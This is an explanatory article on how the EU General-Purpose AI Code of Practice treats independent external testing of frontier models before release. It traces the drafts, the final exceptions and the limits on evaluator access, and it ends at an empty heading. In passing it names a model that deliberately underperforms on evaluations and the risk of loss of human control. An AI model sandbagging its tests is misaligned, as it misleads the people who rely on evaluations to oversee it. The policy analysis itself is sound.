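# Independent external evaluation of frontier AI models in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

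## What the EU code is and who may test a model

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that sets out one way for AI companies to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter is for companies that develop the most capable models. While independent experts were drafting that chapter in 2024 and 2025, AI companies, professional evaluators and safety researchers disagreed particularly over whether a company could be the only one to test its own frontier model before release.

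Under the Act, a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market is a "provider". Before release, the provider controls all access to the model, so nobody else can check the provider's test results without its permission. The provider usually knows the model better than any outsider could, but it also bears the cost when a bad result delays the launch.

### The duties in the AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply only to those "with systemic risk". A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can competently do a wide range of tasks. Systemic risk is the legal term for a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely through the EU market, harming public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

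Article 51 of the EU AI Act, *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, puts a model in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A provider can calculate that number before anyone tests the model. If the provider thinks its model does not belong in the class, it can present its arguments to the Commission, which accepts or rejects them.

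The threshold is a crude measure, and it covers more models as training runs grow. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and told the Commission to use its powers to keep the class small. The threshold in the Act was still 10^25 as of 27 July 2026.

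Once a model is in the class, its provider has four duties under Article 55(1), part of the EU AI Act's *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. In plain words, it must:

- (a) evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, which includes attacking it on purpose ("adversarial testing") and documenting the attempts, in order to find and reduce systemic risks;
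- (b) assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, selling it or using it;
- (c) keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, and to national authorities where appropriate;
- (d) give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattack.

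The dispute over outside testing starts from point (a), which requires the provider to perform an evaluation but does not specify who must carry it out. Recital 114, in the Act's preamble, mentions independent external testing, but whether that mention can support a duty is a separate legal dispute.

The four duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had the power to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

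### What the Code is, and what signing it changes

Article 55(1) does not specify how hard to attack a model or how much evidence is enough. The Code supplies that detail. Of its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, only the last deals with systemic risk.

According to the European Commission, thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting of the code. Nine were responsible for the Safety and Security chapter: the chairs Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, and six vice-chairs. Companies commented on the drafts but did not write them.

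The Code creates no obligations of its own. A provider that signs it, a "signatory", can use its adherence to show that it meets its duties under the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that the Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for that purpose. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states in its objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

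Article 55(2) gives a "presumption of conformity" to providers that follow harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. The presumption means that regulators will assume these providers obey the law. The Code is a stopgap until such standards exist, and following it does not give providers the presumption, although CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that signatories gain it.

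Signatories do get a simpler relationship with the regulator. In its guidelines for providers, the European Commission (2025) commits to focusing its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, and says it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. The guidelines also mention a stronger option, in which the Commission could approve a code by a formal legal act and so give it general validity across the EU. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, removed that option by replacing the paragraph that contained it. The Commission now only has to publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate. The amendments did not change Articles 51 to 55.

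Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A signatory may withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025).

A provider that does not sign the Code must still meet all four duties and show that it does so by "alternative adequate means". The European Commission expects such a company to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. The AI Office may also ask it more often for information, and for access to evaluate the model itself, because the Office will know less about how the company works. The Code therefore has some influence on companies that did not sign it. If a non-signatory tests its model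 only in-house, a gap analysis will reveal the difference from the Code, and the company will have to argue that its approach is adequate.

### What a model evaluation involves

A model evaluation is a test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. The methods vary widely in cost. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a computer can often score. In red-teaming, people try to make the model misbehave. A human uplift study measures how much better people perform a task with the model than without it.

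Every signatory must assess the risk that its model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and the Code's description of that risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". One way to test for this is to measure whether the model helps a novice with a dangerous biological task. A virology quiz would not measure this, because it tests the model's knowledge of virology rather than what an untrained person could do with its help.

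An uplift study comes closer. The evaluators recruit people with no laboratory background and randomly divide them into two groups. Everyone gets the same task, a harmless stand-in for one step in making a pathogen, with the same time limit and ordinary internet access. One group also gets the model. Specialists grade the work without knowing who had the model. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates.

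Uplift is simple to calculate but hard to interpret. In an invented example with 50 people in each group, 5 succeed without the model and 10 succeed with it, so the uplift is 10 percentage points. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +24 points, so the data are consistent with a model that gives no help and with one that gives a great deal. A company could accurately report either that it found no statistically significant uplift or that the success rate doubled, depending on whether it was in a hurry or worried.

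An evaluation's result depends heavily on choices the evaluators make before testing starts. The public version of a model may refuse to answer, which can look like a lack of ability, so the Code provides for access, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators also have to draw out what the model can do with good prompts, suitable tools and sometimes extra training, which specialists call elicitation. The chapter that the European Commission published requires elicitation to at least match what the relevant misusers could manage and to reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. Its general standard of rigour requires results to be accurate within the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. For most risks and methods, the chapter treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum to design, run and analyse an evaluation.

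Each signatory then uses the result to decide whether the model's risks are acceptable. It defines in advance, in a document called its framework, the risk levels and the method it will use to make this decision. It must carry out a full risk assessment before it places the model on the market, and it may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. It sends the AI Office a Model Report with the relevant results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If nobody else has tested the model, the report covers only tests that the company itself designed, ran and scored.

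### Who can run the test

**Internal testing** is done by the provider's own staff. The Code sets standards for them too. The team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the relevant risk, and indicative qualifications include a relevant doctorate or three years of directly relevant work. For the novice study, an internal team can usually use the least restricted version of the model and work with the engineers who trained it without negotiating a contract, but its members are employed by the company that wants to release the model.

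A provider can instead hire an outsider, such as a specialist testing firm or a university group, to run or repeat the study. Under the Code, an "independent external" evaluator must not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or for its management, and must be free from the signatory's control in reaching conclusions. Contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies are meant to help secure that freedom. Even a highly skilled laboratory would have trouble meeting this definition if it relied on the signatory's fees for its income.

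A government body can test a model if the law empowers it to or the company consents. The AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models but does not require it to test every model before release. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to impose fines when enforcing the Act. The UK's AI Security Institute, a state body with technical staff from several leading laboratories, has no regulation to enforce, so it depends on companies to give it access to models before launch.

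**An audit** examines the company's practices, and an auditor may never touch the model. For the novice study, an auditor would read the protocol, check whether staff had followed it, and find out whether an alarming result had reached the people who decided on the release. Signatories must assign someone to assure the board, or another suitable independent body, that risk management is adequate, with support from an internal audit function and from outside assurance "as appropriate". Smaller companies may have their board do the checking. Audits and evaluations catch different failures. A company can follow its own procedure exactly when the procedure measures the wrong thing, and only a new test would reveal that. An outside evaluator with three weeks of access to the model will probably not discover that managers ignored last year's findings.

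The disagreement over the Code is mainly about whether a signatory must hire an independent external evaluator before releasing a model, and what would excuse it from doing so.

### From first draft to final text

The rules on who may test a model changed over the Code's three drafts and final version. The drafters held their opening meeting on 30 September 2024 and published the first draft on 14 November. The plan at that point was for four rounds of drafting, ending in April 2025, according to an announcement on the news site IEU Monitoring (2024). The second draft followed on 19 December 2024.

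The third draft came out on 11 March 2025. It contained 16 commitments on safety and security, compared with 10 in the final text, and by then the target for completion had moved to May (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). After each draft, companies, researchers, civil society groups and member states could send written comments and take part in working groups, and the providers had their own workshops. The European Commission counted more than 1,400 participants and over 1,600 written submissions across the process.

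The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, a little over three weeks before the duties in Article 55 began to apply.

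## How the requirement changed from draft to draft

The requirement for external evaluation grew stronger through the third draft, and the final text then partly weakened it. Under the first draft, a company could have argued that almost any outside involvement was enough. The second draft set out when a company had to bring in outsiders, and the third made outside assessment the default for every identified risk. The final text kept that default but reduced the work that outsiders have to do. The drafters also added and later removed some protections for evaluators, often without explanation.

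A hypothetical example helps show how the drafts differ. A company has a new model that is slightly better than its predecessor at troubleshooting virology experiments. Two rivals already sell closed models in the EU that are even better at this. The company employs good biosecurity specialists and wants to know whether it must also hire outside evaluators before release.

### The first draft: testing "as appropriate"

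The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) devoted a separate measure, Measure 17, to outside assessment. Signatories would commit "to enable meaningful independent expert risk and mitigation assessment" of their models throughout the lifecycle, "as appropriate, especially for high severity tiers". Each company would sort its model's capabilities into these tiers by level of danger. The assessment might involve testing the model, but it might also consist of reviewing the company's evidence, safeguards or safety documents, so a document review alone could arguably have satisfied the measure.

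Sub-Measure 17.1 was firmer. The drafters wrote that Signatories "will ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and named the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators" as possible testers. The testing was meant to make the assessment of risks and mitigations more accurate and to give people outside the company some assurance. Sub-Measure 17.1 was a means of satisfying Measure 17, which included the qualifier "as appropriate", and the drafters did not define "sufficient". Because 17.1 did not repeat that qualifier, quoting it alone can make the first draft look like a strict mandate.

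The draft did not settle how much external evaluation a small gain in virology called for. The invented company could have argued that it needed little more than two professors to read its internal results, and the AI Office could have replied that 17.1 called for testing.

Sub-Measure 17.2 covered the period after deployment. Signatories would enable "meaningful independent testing", again "as appropriate". This could include giving independent researchers access and resources, and assuring them that the company would not retaliate against legitimate research. Such assurances matter because a company can threaten to sue researchers who deliberately make its model misbehave, or close their accounts.

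Other parts of the draft also gave outside parties a role. Sub-Measure 10.3 provided for "the validation of key results by qualified third parties", especially for severe risks. This was arguably the firmest third-party duty in the draft, since it used "shall" without "as appropriate". Under 13.7, each company would have its safety report reviewed, internally at lower levels of severity and externally at higher ones. Under 14.3, the company would state in its framework when a decision to develop or deploy a model needed input or authorisation from outside bodies such as the AI Office. However, 10.2 allowed "internal or external" evaluators to run the main tests, provided they were qualified for the risk.

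The drafters had not settled the matter. In boxes of open questions, they asked when independent assessment before deployment was appropriate and when it seemed "counterproductive or unnecessary". They also asked whether experts should come in before or during training, and how the depth of access, the time and the security precautions should vary with the risk. In another box, they asked what makes a third-party evaluator "appropriate", how the Code could allow for "the current immaturity of the industry", and whether the AI Office could help providers, especially small ones, get an independent assessment. The drafters had therefore expressed doubts in the text about whether enough good evaluators existed before companies had seen a draft.

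The draft also contained an early form of the later exception for similar models. In the recitals to the rules on systemic risk, the drafters wrote that comprehensive measures were less necessary where a company had good reason to expect a model to have the same high-impact capabilities as models already in safe use. They applied this to risk management in general and did not connect it to outside testing.

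### The second draft: two conditions and a way out

The first draft drew 354 submissions, and five weeks after publishing it, the drafters had rewritten the measure almost completely. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the measure became Commitment 16, "External risk assessment". Its opening sentence still contained "as appropriate", but Measure 16.1 specified when outside assessment was due.

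Before placing a model on the market, signatories would have "qualified external assessors conduct relevant parts of risk assessment". The duty applied separately to each systemic risk, and only if one of two conditions held:

- the provider could not supply sufficient evidence that the model posed no additional risk beyond that of models with systemic risk already on the EU market;
- the provider lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for example because the assessment required sensitive national security information.

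A company could provide the evidence required by the first condition by showing that its new model was similar to one already on sale. The drafters defined two models as similar if their architecture, training, capabilities, safeguards and deployment matched so closely that most AI safety researchers would expect a very similar risk profile. AI safety researchers are not surveyed before a launch, so a company would have had to guess what most of them would expect or ask the AI Office.

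The hypothetical company would have had a good case for testing its model without external evaluators. It could argue that the model added nothing to the risk from its rivals' models, which were already on the EU market and better at virology. It would have met the second condition because it had in-house specialists. The draft therefore put most of the burden on whichever company first reached a new level of capability.

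Even a company that met a condition could rely on its own assessment and justify this in its Model Report if it made a "good faith effort" and found no qualified assessor. That effort included searching early and giving any assessor early notice. Measure 6.1 required evaluators, including any outside evaluators the company needed, to be ready before the final training run began.

The drafters also answered their own question about who counted as a suitable assessor. Assessors had to be recognised by the AI Office or meet four criteria: expertise in the relevant risk, skill in model evaluation (if they were to do any), adequate information security, and "sufficient levels of independence from the provider". The last criterion required safeguards such as contract terms that ensured impartial results and a policy on conflicts of interest. The AI Office and other government bodies could do the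 assessment themselves.

If the assessors evaluated a model, the company had to give them sufficient access, information, time and resources. It also had to guarantee that they could report their results independently and that it would not retain their experiments or retaliate against them. It would take the findings into account in its release decision and include them in the Model Report, where it also had to record any disagreement.

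#### Why the drafters added the conditions

In explaining this revision, the drafters said that some stakeholders had asked for stricter rules than those in the first draft, while others had wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. Providers in particular argued that there were still too few established evaluators. They also feared a "de facto pre-approval regime", in which a company could not release a model until an outsider had agreed, and suggested that outside assessment might be unnecessary and onerous.

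The drafters meant the conditions as a compromise, which they considered consistent with Recital 114 of the AI Act. To ease fears of pre-approval, they pointed out that the assessment went into the Model Report, which was not due until deployment, and that a company could reject the assessors' recommendations. They also chose not to require assessors to be resident in the EU, so that governments could recognise one another's results.

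Similar worries probably affected another measure. The first draft referred to decisions that might "require authorisation from external actors". The second draft added that companies only had to disclose whether outsiders had a say, not give them one.

#### What happened to testing after release

The rules on testing after release became much more detailed. Measure 16.2 required "sufficient exploratory assessment by external assessors", meaning research into unexpected problems as well as known ones. Providers of closed models would create a "safe harbour", a set of rules protecting researchers who acted in good faith from legal or financial consequences. The drafters wrote that few people had objected to the first version of this measure.

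The drafters also attached six possible performance indicators to Measure 16.2, intended to make compliance easier to check. They proposed none for Measure 16.1. One indicator was that independent assessors received access to deployed models within 30 days of a formal request, barring exceptional circumstances. Another was a policy that let assessors publish their findings after giving the company 60 days' notice. The other four concerned written access rules, bug bounties, the safe harbour policy, and the inclusion of all independent test results in the Model Report. The 30-day limit applied only to deployed models, so it would not have helped an evaluator who wanted to test a model before its release.

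#### Access for evaluators

Under Measure 10.9, internal and external evaluators would get enough time, model access, engineering support and computing budget to work to a rigorous scientific standard. Signatories would also work "towards giving more model evaluators, internal and external, grey- and white-box access". With grey-box access, an evaluator can see some of the model's internal workings. White-box access covers all of them, including the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Signatories committed only to making progress towards wider access, and they could weigh its benefit against the risk to the model's security.

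The second draft was stricter about the quality of an outside assessment and clearer about when one was due, but looser in that it limited the duty to some risks and excused a failed search for an assessor. It also dropped the first draft's Sub-Measure 10.3, which had provided for third parties to validate key results. The second draft instead required results to be reproducible, and reproduction by another party was only one way to show this. A possible indicator set a target of reproducing 50% of evaluations in the highest risk tier. The drafters explained that most changes to this part answered requests for clearer definitions, but they did not mention removing the validation duty.

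### The third draft: outside assessment by default

After another 336 submissions, the drafters reversed the rule to make external assessment the default. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required companies to have independent external assessors assess every systemic risk the company had identified, unless an exception applied. The assessments had to include model evaluations and take place before release. The Commission's separate list of commitments summarized the rule, saying that companies would obtain such assessments "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe".

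The change from "if" to "unless" is less dramatic than it looks. In the second draft, the provider already had to produce the evidence that would release it from the duty. The larger change was in what counted as evidence. A company could no longer compare its model with the market in general. It had to name a reference model that met four conditions:

- it was available on the market;
- it had gone through the Code's risk management process and met the responsible company's criteria for acceptable risk, or had come onto the market before 2 May 2025;
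- it had no known material safety or security flaws;
- the company had enough insight into its architecture, capabilities and safeguards, which the drafters assumed for the company's own models and for fully open-source ones.

The new model then had to be "similarly safe as or safer than" the reference model. That meant no new or different risk scenarios, no additional capabilities or types of input and output, and benchmark scores that were "all lower or equal".

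After this change, the invented company could no longer have avoided external evaluation. It would have had to find outside assessors for all the systemic risks it had identified, not only the biological ones. It could not use its rivals' closed models as a reference because it did not know enough about how they worked. It could use its own previous model, but the new one scored higher on virology.

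The draft's second condition had a weakness, because a model released before 2 May 2025 could serve as the reference without having been through the Code's process. Later models could then be exempt from outside testing even if no outsider had ever tested the reference model.

#### Which exceptions were new

In this draft, the drafters added an exception for a "safely derived model" after feedback from stakeholders. Roughly, this was a model that a company had developed from an earlier one that already met the draft's conditions for safety. It was the second situation in which outside assessment might be unnecessary. A company that relied on the exception had to explain in the Model Report how both the original and the derived model qualified.

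The exception for similar models had appeared earlier, but the detailed criteria were new. The drafters wrote that stakeholders had asked what similarity meant and what evidence would be enough.

The drafters also kept the exemption for companies that looked for an outside evaluator and found none, but made it more demanding. Companies now had to make "best efforts" to find one, rather than a "good faith effort", for example through a public call open for at least two weeks. A company that still found nobody had to explain this in its Model Report, as before, but now also had to allow for the extra risk and uncertainty when deciding whether the model was safe enough to release. In principle, it would therefore need a wider safety margin than a company that had obtained an outside assessment, though the drafters did not specify how much wider.

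Two changes favoured providers. The duty would not start until 2 November 2025. The drafters described this as a grace period for finding assessors, in response to continuing concerns that the field was immature. Providers could also reject any assessor who would not agree to protect commercially confidential information, and the drafters confirmed that they could do so even if no qualified assessor was left.

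#### What evaluators gained and lost

The third draft contained the most detailed rules on access so far. Under Measure II.4.11, evaluation teams would receive what they needed to draw out a model's abilities. Depending on the case, this included:

- the right to fine-tune the model, that is, to train it further;
- its logits, the raw scores from which it chooses the next piece of text;
- its written chain of reasoning;
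- a version without safeguards.

Grey-box and white-box access depended on a case-by-case assessment. The drafters gave 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. They also limited the access companies should provide to "the lowest level of access sufficient for rigorous model evaluations". An evaluator who wanted more would have had to show that less access was not enough.

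The word "independent", dropped from the heading in December, returned in this draft. However, the draft no longer listed sufficient independence from the provider among the qualifications for assessors, and it removed the examples of impartial contracts and conflict-of-interest policies. It also removed the explicit guarantees that pre-release evaluators would be protected from retaliation and could report independently. Under the rules for Model Reports, outside assessors still controlled the publication of their findings, subject to existing confidentiality obligations. The drafters gave no reason for these changes in their summary.

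The drafters did explain why they reduced the AI Office's role. Stakeholders had worried about its being named as a potential evaluator. The drafters replied that they had never meant the Office would necessarily take part before a model's release, and that companies could choose any assessor who met the criteria. Recognition by the AI Office remained one way for an assessor to qualify.

#### What happened to the indicators

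The drafters removed all performance indicators from the third draft and told readers not to expect them in the final Code. In their comments on other measures, they called the indicators inflexible and "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet an indicator without achieving its purpose. Some stakeholders had also mistaken the indicators for binding rules. The drafters wrote that they had instead "sharpened the reporting Commitments".

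The draft dropped the 30-day limit for granting outside researchers access, along with the promise of "non-restrictive access to deployed models", a phrase that had concerned stakeholders. But the text of Measure II.11.2 now included counterparts to several of the old indicators. Companies would have to contribute to a safe harbour regime, and could normally delay publication by at most 30 days, half the notice period in the second draft. They would also run a research programme with free credits and give suitable researchers access to models without certain safeguards. A company could avoid these requirements by making its model fully open source.

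LexisNexis (2025), a legal publisher, summarised the third draft as a shift from prescriptive rules to results-focused expectations, with more room for providers. That fairly describes much of the text, including the removal of the indicators, but not the rule on testing before release, which had become harder to avoid. Nine days after the draft came out, the think tank interface (2025) wrote that mandatory external assessment before deployment "remains fiercely contested", and called stringent third-party assessments vital.

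### The final text: a default with a narrower task

The final Code, published by the European Commission, puts the rule in an appendix on model evaluations. It requires external evaluators to conduct only those evaluations, whereas the third draft required them to conduct entire systemic risk assessments. The final Code also drops the grace period and the separate exception for safely derived models. Two exceptions remain, one for similarly safe or safer models and one for providers whose search for evaluators fails.

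The drafters did not explain these changes. In the statement that accompanied the Code, the chairs and vice-chairs mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but did not connect either to external evaluation.

The narrower task is the best evidence for the view that the duty became weaker. A systemic risk assessment involves working out how a model could cause harm, estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be, and testing the model. An outsider who only does the testing can report, for example, that novices did twice as well with the model's help. The company then judges whether that makes an attack more likely and whether the risk is acceptable.

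The final rule is stricter than the first draft, though. To skip outside testing, a company must now qualify for one of two written exceptions, whereas under the first draft it could decide for itself that such testing was not "appropriate". The first draft did not make clear whether the hypothetical company needed outside assessors, the second probably let it test alone, and the third required outside assessors. The final text may let it test alone again, because minor gains in capability no longer count if they do not materially increase the risk.

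### The four texts side by side

| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests** | Independent experts, such as the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators | Qualified external assessors, who may include the AI Office and other government bodies | Independent external assessors, either recognised by the AI Office or qualified under the draft's criteria | Independent external evaluators, qualified under the Code's criteria, in addition to the company's own team |
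| **What they do** | Test the model; possibly review evidence, mitigations and documents | Conduct relevant parts of the risk assessment | Conduct systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations | Conduct model evaluations |
| **When** | Before deployment, and afterwards as appropriate | Before market placement, with exploratory work afterwards | Before market placement from 2 November 2025, with a research programme afterwards | Before market placement, with free access for an adequate number of evaluators afterwards |
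| **How binding before release** | Companies "will ensure sufficient" testing, under a measure that applies "as appropriate" | A commitment for each risk that meets one of two conditions | The default for all identified systemic risks | The default for each systemic risk |
| **Exceptions before release** | None listed | No duty if the company shows that the model adds no risk and has the expertise to assess it; internal assessment allowed after a failed good-faith search | Safely derived model; similarly safe or safer model; search failed despite best efforts | Similarly safe or safer model; search failed despite early efforts |
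| **Access before release** | Enough time, model access and computing budget | The same, plus engineering support and progress towards grey- and white-box access | The lowest level sufficient for rigorous work, with grey- and white-box access case by case; 20 business days as an example | Adequate access, including internals and the version with the fewest safeguards as appropriate; 20 business days as an example |

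## The final rule and its two exceptions

Appendix 3.5 of the Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to have adequately qualified independent external evaluators carry out model evaluations for each systemic risk, in addition to the tests their own staff run. A signatory can go without external evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model, or if the signatory searched for evaluators and could not appoint any.

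### When the duty applies

Every signatory must assess at least four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It must also assess any others it identifies for the model. The external evaluation requirement applies to each risk separately, so a company that has hired a biosecurity laboratory still needs an external evaluator to test the model's cyberattack risk, unless an exception covers that risk.

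The duty is part of the full risk assessment that comes before a release. Quick automated checks during training do not require external evaluators. After release, the Code requires another full assessment whenever a company has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for releasing the model no longer holds, for instance because further training or a new tool has materially changed what the model can do. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before customers get the new version.

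A company must also reassess its most capable models and update their Model Reports at least every six months. It can skip this for a model that has not changed, that it will follow with a more capable one within a month, or that is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. When reassessing a model, the company may reuse earlier work that is still appropriate, so one outside study could cover several minor updates.

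The Code does not specify how many independent external evaluators a company needs or how much of the testing they must do. Their work must meet the same scientific standards as internal evaluations, but a company could still argue that one careful external study per risk is enough and leave the rest of the testing to its own staff.

The company decides whether the risk is acceptable, and evaluators cannot veto a release. The company must explain in the Model Report why it chose those evaluators and whether and how their findings influenced its decision. It must also include any available reports from them, as far as confidentiality allows.

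### The exception for similar models

Companies often release several closely related models, and testing each one from scratch would be wasteful. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, used Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models to explain the exception's purpose. If a company trains all three together, shows that Opus (the largest) is safe, and gives the other two similar safeguards, it needs to do little more for them. Campos, who founded the risk management organisation SaferAI, called the clause "pretty broad ranging". It is broad because a company can use it for a successor to an old model as well as for a smaller version of a new one.

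To use the exception, a company chooses a reference model and then compares the new model with it, one risk at a time.

#### What can serve as the reference

A model can be the reference for a given risk if it meets all of these conditions:

- it was on the market before the Code came out on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report;
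- the company has enough insight into its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, as well as its "affordances", meaning what its tools and surroundings allow it to do;
- there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risk is unacceptable.

The Code presumes that a company has enough insight into its own models. It presumes the same for another developer's model if the company has everything it would need to run the full assessment itself, including the model's weights. A company therefore cannot rely on the presumption for a rival's closed model. Even with an open model, having the weights may not be enough if the developer has not published how it trained the model.

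As in the third draft, an older model can be the reference even if no outsider has tested it. This matters less for frontier models than it did in 2025, because a leading model released in late 2026 will score far above any model released before July 2025. It matters more for smaller and cheaper models, which may still be comparable to those older models.

#### How the comparison works

The company starts by identifying the new model's risks. If it can reasonably foresee a materially different way for the model to cause harm, the exception does not apply to that risk. For example, a model that can operate laboratory equipment might create a biological risk scenario that its text-only predecessor did not.

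The company then compares the two models' scores on relevant "light-weight" benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art. All of the new model's scores must be equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard a minor increase in capability that does not materially increase the risk.

Finally, the provider looks for other differences, such as a new architecture, weaker safeguards or access to more tools. It cannot use the exception if it knows of a difference that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, or if it has any other reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially increased.

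Benchmarks are the most objective part of this comparison, but they measure danger imperfectly. The evaluation organisation METR warned in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, that benchmark scores do not map clearly to the capacity for real-world harm. A benchmark also can no longer detect an improvement once both models get nearly everything right. The requirement for state-of-the-art benchmarks should exclude such tests, though the company chooses which benchmarks to run.

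When information about the reference model is incomplete or the measurements are imprecise, the company must use a safety margin wide enough to account for this. Uncertainty should therefore make the exception harder to use. The Code does not specify how wide the margin must be.

Each comparison is between individual model versions. For example, a company may offer the public a version that refuses dangerous requests and offer vetted security researchers one that does not. The researchers' version does not automatically qualify as similarly safe just because the public version does.

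ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) criticises the exception on the grounds that models with similar architectures can pose different risks depending on who uses them, where and how. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting, is right that similar architecture proves little, but architecture is only one part of the test. The Code also lists release strategy and the number of users among the sources of systemic risk, so a company that planned to offer a similar model to far more people would have to consider whether this created a new risk. ALLAI's concern applies more to letting the company itself judge whether the difference matters.

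#### Whether small improvements can add up

Suppose a company releases five updates in a row, each scoring two points higher than the last on a test of cyberattack skills. No single step looks material, but the fifth update is ten points above the original. If every update could be the reference for the next, the company might never have to bring in outside evaluators.

The Code does not clearly rule this out. A reference model from after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment process. The same appendix elsewhere describes similarly safe models as having skipped or reduced parts of that process, which suggests that an exempt model cannot be a reference. If so, the company would have to compare its fifth update with the original. But it could argue that each update had completed every part of the process that applied to it. The stricter reading fits better with the Code's recitals,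 which call for interpreting the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

#### What the exception lifts, and when it lapses

A company that uses the exception for a risk also does not have to give outside researchers free access to test the model for that risk after release. The Code also does not require it to publish a summary of the Model Report for a similarly safe or safer model. A company can therefore use the same judgement about similarity to avoid outside testing before and after release and to avoid publishing an account of its own tests.

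The AI Office still receives a Model Report. In it, the company must justify its choice of reference model and show how the new model passed the comparison.

If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or complete everything it skipped, including any outside evaluation. This might happen if researchers discover, for example, that users can easily bypass the reference model's safeguards against biological misuse. The loss of status alone does not oblige the company under the Code to withdraw the newer model during those six months. But the two models are similar by definition, so the same discovery may well make the newer model's risk unacceptable. If it does, the company must improve the safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the newer model without waiting for the six months to end.

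### The exception for a failed search

A company may also release a model without outside testing if it fails to appoint adequately qualified independent external evaluators. To rely on this exception, it must have:

- made early efforts to find them, "such as through a public call open for 20 business days";
- promptly notified the evaluators it identified.

The public call is an example, so a company could search in another way, such as by approaching every specialist laboratory it knows. The Code does not define "early" or "promptly". A public call of the suggested length, followed by the 20-business-day minimum for most evaluations, takes eight weeks, plus the time needed to choose an evaluator, sign a contract and set up secure access. A company that opened its call a month before launch would therefore struggle to show that it had searched early.

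The exception applies when a company fails to "appoint" evaluators, which is broader than failing to find them. A company can find a qualified evaluator and still fail to agree on a contract because they disagree about money, liability or publication. METR's template paraphrases the condition more narrowly, as applying to a company that finds no qualified evaluators. The difference would matter in a dispute because the Code does not specify which reasons for failure count.

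A company also decides, at least initially, whether the evaluators who answered its call were adequately qualified. In October 2026, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reported that the AI Office was developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. If companies and evaluators can both see the criteria, a company that turns away a high-scoring evaluator will need a better explanation.

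#### Allowing for the missing test

If nobody outside the company has tested a model, the company's staff are more likely to have missed something. The company must account for this added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Under the Code, every such decision already includes a safety margin for problems such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities. METR reads the exception as requiring a wider margin. This is the natural reading, although Appendix 3.5 mentions only the uncertainty.

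Suppose a company has determined that its safeguards are inadequate for any model that solves at least 60% of the tasks in a biology test. It normally keeps a margin of 10 points, so it will release a model that scores up to 50%. Without an outside evaluation, it widens the margin to 15 points, which lowers the limit to 45%. It could therefore release a model that scores 47% only if outside evaluators had confirmed the result.

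However, the company chooses the size of the increase. It could add one point instead of five, and the example model would pass. The company must give details of its safety margins in the Model Report, so the AI Office can at least ask how it chose the number.

The exception is available however dangerous the model is. A company whose model is far more capable than any before it can use the exception on the same terms as a company with a mediocre model. Either company must have searched adequately for evaluators and must still find the risk acceptable.

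#### Help for small companies

Small and medium-sized enterprises, and the slightly larger "small mid-caps", must follow the same rule. They may ask the AI Office for help, and the Office "may provide support or resources". The Code does not guarantee them money, an evaluator or extra time. They may also include less detail in their Model Reports, to the extent that their size and capacity make this necessary.

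### Who decides whether an exception applies

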